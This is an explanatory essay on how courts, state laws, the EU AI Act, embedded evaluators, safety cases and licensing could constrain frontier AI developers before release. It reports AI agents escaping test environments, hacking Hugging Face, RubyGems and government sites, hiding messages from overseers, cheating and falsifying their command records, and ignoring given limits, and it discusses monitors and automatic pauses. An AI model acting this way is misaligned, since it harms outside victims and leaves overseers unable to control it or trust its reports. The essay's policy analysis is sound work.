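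The eight states did something similar. Their suits accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The order the states want against self-improving models would go far beyond ChatGPT.

Because OpenAI sells a product, these states had a way to challenge what it does internally. A developer that sold nothing would be harder to challenge this way, which fits the critics' view that release is what exposes a company to the law.

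#### Suing over risk

The nonprofits' case comes closest to asking a court to act before any injury. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. They argue that the five companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community. They cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger of human extinction, and incidents in which agents escaped from tests.

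If they won, the critics' second premise, that liability requires an injury, would be much weaker. But a judge might hesitate to rule on even one training run, and in this case would have to rule on a whole industry and stop some companies because of what another company's agents had done.

#### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has fewer of these problems, because he is suing on behalf of the state and over events that have already happened. The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, IBTimes UK reports. Bonta accuses OpenAI of deliberately testing risky models in an insecure environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its precautions, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which summarizes NBC News' coverage. The state has not yet had to prove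 these claims.

The penalties might be trivial. California says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could instead count each of the agents' actions as a violation. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which would bring the total to about $88 million. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annual revenue was running at more than $40 billion. That is about $110 million a day, so even the larger penalty would be less than one day's revenue.

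By delaying its next model, an injunction could cost OpenAI far more than damages would. Unlike damages, it wouldn't depend on how much Hugging Face lost or how much OpenAI could pay. But a judge would have to write an order that engineers could follow, and an order not to hack anyone would specify the result without specifying how to achieve it. The judge would then have to find out whether the engineers had followed the order.

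### Inquiries and further incidents

Politicians and regulators could demand information without first showing that they had been injured. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI and other developers. But Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach did not cause it.

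More incidents came to light after July. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. They had also got into Australian government websites, including one that held health information. According to Florida's motion, the number of known hacks had risen to several dozen by 25 September, including attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The motion adds that agents had leaked ChatGPT users' images online. National Law Review also mentions an attempt on the United Nations' website.

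Most of these organisations seem to have been unable to complain earlier. The RubyGems attack took place two months before the Hugging Face breach, but it became part of a lawsuit only after the breach prompted people to look for other cases.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI voluntarily made large sacrifices. It halted the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, except for one version that it missed until 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

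In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*. It still began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

On 20 September another agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said training would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

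No court ordered OpenAI to take these steps. It stopped the tests the day before it told the public about them, and it had announced the September pause by 25 September, a few days before Florida's motion and LASST's suit. OpenAI may have expected to be sued, but it also had reasons unrelated to the courts. Agents had taken over parts of its own research systems, and a model that ignored its limits would be hard to sell.

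The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the easiest to explain by market pressure, since the model was about to become a product. Shutting down the research model is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI had never planned to sell it. But that shutdown came after the breach had become public, so there is no way to tell how much of the decision was due to embarrassment.

### Whether customers left

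*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars. Even $100 million would be only 0.25 percent of the company's $40 billion annual revenue.

Reports of OpenAI's total revenue show no sign of customers leaving. Its finance chief gave an annual rate of more than $20 billion for 2025. A report on 13 August, three weeks after the breach became public, gave a figure of more than $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios reported nearly $70 billion. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' questions about the figure. If both later reports were accurate and measured the same thing, revenue grew by about three quarters in less than seven weeks, so fast that the comparison is doubtful.

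Even reliable figures would not isolate the effect of the breach, because demand for AI was growing quickly and GPT-6 Astra came out between the two reports. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the breach. The most one can say is that any loss of customers was too small to show up in the figures.

This is unsurprising, because the breach hardly affected customers. OpenAI said the breach had no effect on their data or on its products. Customers would also have gained little by switching to Anthropic or Google, whose models had broken into other companies too.

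### If the harm had stayed inside

If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems and never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably still have caught them on 19 July, since that day's alarm was about its own computers. It would also have had good reason to stop the tests. But Hugging Face would have had nothing to announce, LASST would have had no hack to sue over, and California might never have started asking questions.

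OpenAI's response to the late June incident suggests how it might have treated a purely internal one. Agents controlled one of its servers for over a week. The company took the server offline, made repairs and was running hacking tests again two days later. It told the public nothing about the message board until 5 August, when it described the later attack at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After the July attack, which had an outside victim, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models. That attack was more serious, so a stronger response would be expected, but the two incidents involved the same company and the same test and were only a fortnight apart.

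Some internal harms would not have triggered any alert. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet without permission. On 8 July, agents running on that model found a new way to leave each other messages after OpenAI had blocked the old one. OpenAI doesn't say that the training taught them to do this, but the timing makes it plausible. If a commercial successor had shown the same behavior as a result, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have traced it to a server fault in May.

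California's figures give a rough idea of how many incidents go undisclosed. The state says OpenAI admitted to its investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. Not all were successful attacks, and many may have been minor. If the figures are right, though, the public still did not know about at least 53 of them in mid-November, four months after the breach.

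## Legal duties that apply before release

Customers and courts usually learn about an unreleased model only after something has gone wrong, and often not even then. Legislatures can act earlier by requiring a company to write down its precautions, report to the state or open its records to an auditor before the model has hurt anyone. If such rules are strong enough, the critics' fourth premise is false, because something other than markets and lawsuits constrains developers before release.

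California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover some of this conduct. The laws are so recent that there is little enforcement to study, so most of what follows is based on their wording.

### Which companies the state laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A data centre performing 10^20 operations a second would take about 12 days to reach that total. Reinforcement learning counts towards it, so later training could push a model over the threshold even if pretraining had not, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

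SB 53 can apply to a company that hasn't sold anything. According to the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. Illinois left out the words about intention, so a company there might argue that the law doesn't apply until the training run has passed the threshold.

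Most of the duties, and all of the fines for neglecting them, apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These duties therefore depend on how much a company earns. A company that raised billions from investors, sold nothing and kept its models for its own research could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety plan or send the state its assessments of internal use. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need another law. New York's original law would have covered such a company because its test was based on how much a developer spent on computing, but the state switched to California's revenue test before the law took effect.

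### The safety plan California requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or releasing a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

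Several required parts of the framework concern the period before release. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff. It must explain how it handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight. It must also say how it reviews its risk assessments and precautions when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

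The developer then has to follow its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If the framework promises live monitoring of every internal agent with internet access, and staff run a thousand such agents without it, the developer has broken the law even if the agents behave perfectly, whereas a negligence claim would require an injury.

The weakness is that the company decides what to promise. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and doesn't specify which risks are too high. A developer can weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

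Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. Customers, investors and potential plaintiffs therefore learn nothing from them. The public gets a report on a particular model only when the developer releases that model.

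Three months between reports is long compared with the known intervals before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before announcing it. If a developer reported every 91 days and started using a model at a random point in that cycle, a report would have a 46 percent chance of falling due within the first 42 days. A developer that reported at the end of each calendar quarter and used a model on Mythos Preview's dates would have sent its summary on 31 March, five weeks after widespread use began.

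### Which incidents a developer must report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) emphasised that the public can report incidents too, but outsiders would first have to know about them.

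The definition is narrow. Theft of weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a spy has copied its best model has no duty to report the theft under this provision unless someone is hurt or killed as a result. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

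Under these definitions, it is doubtful whether the state's main reporting rule required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, even though the attack led the company to shut down a whole family of models. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage approaching $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents were deceptive. They tried to disguise their cheating and sometimes falsified the record of their commands. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply. But OpenAI could reply that these deceptions were too small to demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe.

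### Protection for employees

California also protects certain employees who bring the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague evidence of a violation of SB 53 or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

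Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a dangerous fault while fixing training software may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but a dangerous practice may not be a violation if the company never promised to avoid it.

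### New York's registration requirement

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a much weaker replacement on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley, the state removed the requirement for annual independent audits, the protections for whistleblowers and the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also removed the original fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even the ban would have applied only to release, so a company could have kept using the same model internally.

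New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same kind of framework and the same summaries of internal-use assessments as California's law. The summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other government bodies but cannot release them under public-records law. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule.

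New York adds a condition that applies before training. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It doesn't describe any models, and the office doesn't judge whether a training run is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes.

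New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, but it defines an incident the same way California does. The law applies only to models that a company develops, releases or operates at least partly in New York. It could become stronger over time, because the new office can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements, including the sharing of information after an incident.

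### Illinois' independent audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must register each year from then on. From 2028, they must also have a framework and undergo the audits that New York dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The firm also presents the anonymous channel for employees as an advance on California's SB 53, but that law already contains almost the same provision.

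The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the company, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can examine everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the review to take place on its own premises and may restrict note-taking.

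The audit covers conduct before release because the framework applies to internal use and unreleased weights. If a company says only 40 people can copy its weights, an auditor can ask for the access list. California has no equivalent check, and its officials must largely trust the summaries they receive.

The audit tests compliance, though, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could get a good report. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors could face the same commercial pressure to be lenient that cyber insurers faced.

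Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the Act still allows the developer to redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. Officials may therefore not see details they need to judge the security of an unreleased model.

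### California's voluntary auditors

California approved two further laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert AI auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the law as the first framework of its kind in the nation.

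SB 813 places no duty on developers, before or after release. Its final text states that no company has to hire one of the organisations the bill describes, or undergo an audit, as a condition of developing or operating a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The state's audit standards could still have some influence through the courts. If someone sues a company over harm from developing, modifying or using a model, the fact that the company had an audit under those standards is relevant but not conclusive. This applies even if the company never sold the model. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to help show that it took reasonable care, though this is a smaller benefit than the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed for certified companies. Designating auditors could also improve the compulsory audits in Illinois if the same organisations carry them out.

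### When internal use counts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act resembles product law in that most of its duties begin when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. That exclusion would support the critics if it were read alone.

However, Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. Kwon and Casper conclude that the exclusion probably ends when a company starts using the system for real work, even if it never sells the system. Article 2(6) also exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research and development. In their view, this exemption covers a model made to study deceptive behaviour, but not one that helps a company develop its next commercial model.

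The Act also complicates matters for frontier developers by treating models and systems differently. An AI system is a model together with the tools or interface that make it usable. The most relevant duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act's scope provision mentions such models only in connection with placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, a model should count as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system that it puts into service. Kwon and Casper expect this to cover most working internal models, since an agent needs tools and access to the company's computers.

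The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might argue that the exception covers its research agents. A regulator could answer that a model writing the code for the company's next product is essential to that product. Under the recital, models with systemic risk should also always remain subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to defeat the exception for the most capable models. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, and in January 2026 Kwon and Casper described the boundaries as untested.

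Location also matters. A developer that used a model only at its California offices, and never offered it in Europe, would probably not have put it into service in the EU. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a similar limit.

One duty can begin during training. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's criterion for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a company that does not plan to put the model on the market.

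### What the Code of Practice asks during development

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. They re-evaluate a model when they significantly increase its computing power or give it new abilities to act. A developer that let an internal chatbot launch training runs, for example, might have to reconsider its earlier assessment.

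Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout that lifecycle, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model they never release. If the model fell within the Act's scope, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would fit this wording much more easily than California's.

Companies have considerable freedom to decide how strict to be, since they define their own risk levels and which risks they consider acceptable. The detailed Model Report, which contains evaluation results and justifies the model's safety, is due when a company places the model on the market. Before that, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

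### What regulators still cannot find out

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws, one of which is uncertain scope. California and New York both ask developers to review a model before using it "extensively" in-house, but neither state says whether that depends on the number of users, the amount of work or the length of use. Illinois later adopted the same word, also without defining it. A model can gradually go from an experiment to a tool the whole company relies on without anyone making a decision that clearly counts as starting extensive use.

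The next gap arises because internal models change often. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it could be far more capable than the version the company assessed. Each change may be too small to trigger a new disclosure, since the company sets the criteria for a substantial change. A company can also retrain one model into several for different purposes, while the assessment still describes the original.

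Finally, officials depend on the developer for information. They receive summaries without the underlying test data, and when Kwon and Casper wrote, neither California nor New York had a way to verify those summaries. To investigate a company, a regulator must know that it has a model worth investigating, but New York's register identifies only the companies, not their internal models. By contrast, federal inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

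Illinois' annual audits should narrow this last gap from 2028, but they are of little use for a system that changes daily. An auditor might confirm that a company followed its procedures in March without learning much about the model it was using in November.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose better reports as a partial remedy in their guide to reporting on internal model use. A developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that use was safe. The report could focus on the company's most capable or riskiest model, and details about the danger from the company's own employees would mostly go to regulators in confidence. The researchers offer this as one standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU.

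They say that all three already require reports on the safeguards and remaining risks of internal use. This is a generous reading of the American laws, which require only summaries of whatever assessments the company has made. The standard they propose would be most useful as a description of what a good assessment contains, but a developer could ignore it without necessarily breaking either state's law.

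### The fines compared with revenue

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the states' attorneys general can sue for these penalties.

At its August 2026 revenue of more than $40 billion a year, OpenAI took in $1 million in about 13 minutes and $3 million in about 39. The penalty would matter more to the smallest company covered, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue would still take in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

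Suppose a developer's framework promised a precaution that cost $50 million, and the company skipped it. Even if the state detected every violation and a court always imposed the maximum fine, the fines would not exceed the saving until the 18th violation in New York or Illinois, or the 51st in California. The statutes don't explain how to count violations, but a court might count each unprotected model or each day separately.

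The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, which is about 11 days' revenue and 400 times the largest single fine in New York or Illinois. A fine of that size would justify a great deal of caution if the Act applies to the company's unreleased models.

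The state laws may have more effect than their fines alone would. They leave existing tort claims intact, so an injured person could still sue for negligence and point out that the company had broken its own published safety plan. If an attorney general sued publicly, customers and investors would also learn about conduct they couldn't otherwise see. Both effects depend on someone discovering the violation, and most of the information the states receive is confidential.

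### Which activities each law reaches

| Law | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Internal use | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes the company a frontier developer, but needs no approval | Counts towards the computing threshold | Safety plan and confidential summaries | Security plan; thefts reportable only after death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Registration first | As in California | As in California, plus registration | As in California |
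| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; plan and audits from 2028) | Registration first | As in California | As in California, plus registration and annual audits | As in California, plus annual audits |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | Voluntary audits | Voluntary audits |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment under the Code | New assessment under the Code after major changes | Probably covered if the use is in the EU | Reports of serious security breaches under the Code |

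The American laws address internal use and stored weights the most, and training the least. They don't require a developer to check its reinforcement learning environments for tasks that reward cheating, or to stop a run when it finds that a model has learned to cheat. A developer could promise in its framework to do both, and would then have to keep that promise until it published a new version of the framework.

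## What could take the place of market and court pressure

When a company sells a dangerous product, customers discover the faults, courts decide how much care the company should have taken, and the company loses sales or pays damages. Expecting those losses gives it a reason to look for faults early. To replace markets and courts before release, someone has to find out what is going wrong inside the company, determine how careful it should be, and penalize carelessness, all before there are customers or victims.

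The new state laws partly replace market and court pressure, mainly by making developers write safety plans. Other proposals would go further. A company could let independent evaluators work in its offices. It could make its researchers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. A government could require a licence. A legislature could change tort law so that a company that never looked for problems pays extra when its model hurts someone.

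| Proposal | Who learns about faults | Who sets the standard | What a careless company loses | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators, and readers of their reports | Mostly the company | Its reputation | During training and internal use |
| Safety cases | The company's executives | The company | Time, if an executive stops the run | Before and during training |
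| Government licence | A public agency | The law and the agency | Permission to continue | Before training or use, depending on the law |
| Penalties for not investigating | Auditors the company hires | Courts and legislatures | Extra damages, and possibly its directors' own money | After an injury, though fear of it may work earlier |

### Evaluators inside the company

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September 2026. He called on the industry to slow AI progress, and his plan began with evaluators working inside the companies.

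Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

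Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they reach the public. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they report to an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Those findings will influence Anthropic mainly through the customers, investors and politicians who read them, so the arrangement helps with the information problem but adds no new penalty.

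Anthropic lists financial independence among its conditions for a good evaluator, but this is hard to arrange. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. Nonprofits avoid this conflict by using their own money, but few have much. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the field still lacked a viable business model.

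The most likely failure is that a company gradually narrows what evaluators can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the evaluators can get unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems when an evaluation needs them. This access is valuable, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it is much less than an employee has. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four firms is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

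Some of the restrictions apply to the period before release. Transluce cannot publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it had asked to investigate internal incidents more widely and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. The agents' takeover of a server in June 2026 happened during a hacking test, so an evaluator who could examine only one training run might never have heard about it.

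Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk, but have no power to protect them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

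### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a team that wants to run frontier reinforcement learning should submit its safety case to several senior executives, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

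A safety case divides a general assurance into claims that people can check. Apollo's project at OpenAI gives an idea of how this works, because Apollo will assess four of them:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Demanding tests do not provoke the model into subversion.
- The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

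The claims depend on one another. If the monitors cannot detect the reasoning, the lack of any noticed attempt during internal use proves very little. A reviewer who finds a weakness in one claim therefore knows which others to doubt.

Under the new guidelines, the OpenAI team whose agents reached the internet through a package server in May 2026 would have had to argue beforehand that its agents were contained, and a reviewer could have asked about every service the agents could reach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends attacking those services to look for gaps, and keeping records of what agents do that nobody can alter. Such records would also help a later investigator or plaintiff, since some of the agents in July falsified their records.

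Under the guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. This addresses the September incident, in which, according to California, a run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an escape. It would have done less in June, when staff saw the alarm and decided that stopping was unnecessary. An August rule comes closer to covering the June case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that for likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff could not have shown that in June, because the alarm was not false.

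OpenAI also wants developers to be able to find everything they used a misaligned model for, such as producing training data or grading another model's answers. A company that kept such records would have a much better chance of tracing a fault from one model to its successor. Harm passed on in this way is among the hardest kinds for an outsider to prove.

These precautions are expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. On $100 million of computing, monitoring would add $20 million, or 20 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. OpenAI says that stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

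The company that writes the safety case also judges it, and loses money by rejecting it. Giving several people a veto helps only if they look at different evidence. If three executives each have an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, only one flawed run in eight would get past all of them. But if they all rely on a summary from the research team that omits the flaw, none of them will spot it.

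Outside reviewers can find such flaws. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

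OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a wider process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The company says it is building towards safety cases, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

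### Government approval

A government could take the final decision away from the developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a version of this modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations authorised by the government. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

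The proposal would let the government block deployment, and Amodei writes mainly about release. This suits the risk that a model might help customers make weapons, but it suits the other risks less well, since an agent can escape and a model can automate research without the developer releasing anything. The proposal also includes security standards for weights, which would apply before release. But the power to block deployment would not constrain a company that never wanted to sell its model.

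To close that gap, the law would have to require a licence for training or internal use. A developer planning a very large run would tell the agency what abilities it expected the model to have, how it would contain the model and who could copy the weights. The agency could refuse, attach conditions, send inspectors and withdraw the licence if the developer broke its promises.

A licence could also change the race between developers. In the earlier example, each of two companies gained 1 by cutting its safety work, whatever the other did. A penalty averaging more than 1 for each company that did this would remove the gain. If the agency caught only half of these companies, the penalty would have to be more than 2. Each company could then keep up its safety work without worrying that the other would overtake it by cutting its own.

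Licensing would cost developers money mainly through delay. Anthropic's commitment to spend about $450 billion on computing over seven to ten years averages roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a month. A developer waiting for a licence could use its computers for existing customers or smaller experiments, so it would waste only part of that spending. Even so, a slow agency could easily cost a company more than any fine in the state laws.

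A licensing agency's most likely failure would be approving systems it could not evaluate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluations, said that testing becomes less reliable as systems grow more complex, especially when many agents work together. An agency could therefore approve an AI agent that behaved well alone without learning how 1,200 of them would behave together.

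OpenAI now also asks for binding national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and that Congress should require common testing, independent assessment and incident reports. One of his requests would cost developers little and directly help victims. A developer would have to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development or evaluation got past that organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. Victims like the two organisations that never noticed Anthropic's models could then learn that they might have a claim without depending on the developer's goodwill.

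### Making it expensive not to look

Liability discourages developers from looking for evidence against themselves, and Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could counter this. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages or a penalty if it had not made reasonable efforts to discover and disclose what happened. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent people to check periodically for the kind of risk involved. After a catastrophe, officers and directors who had failed to hire such people could be personally liable.

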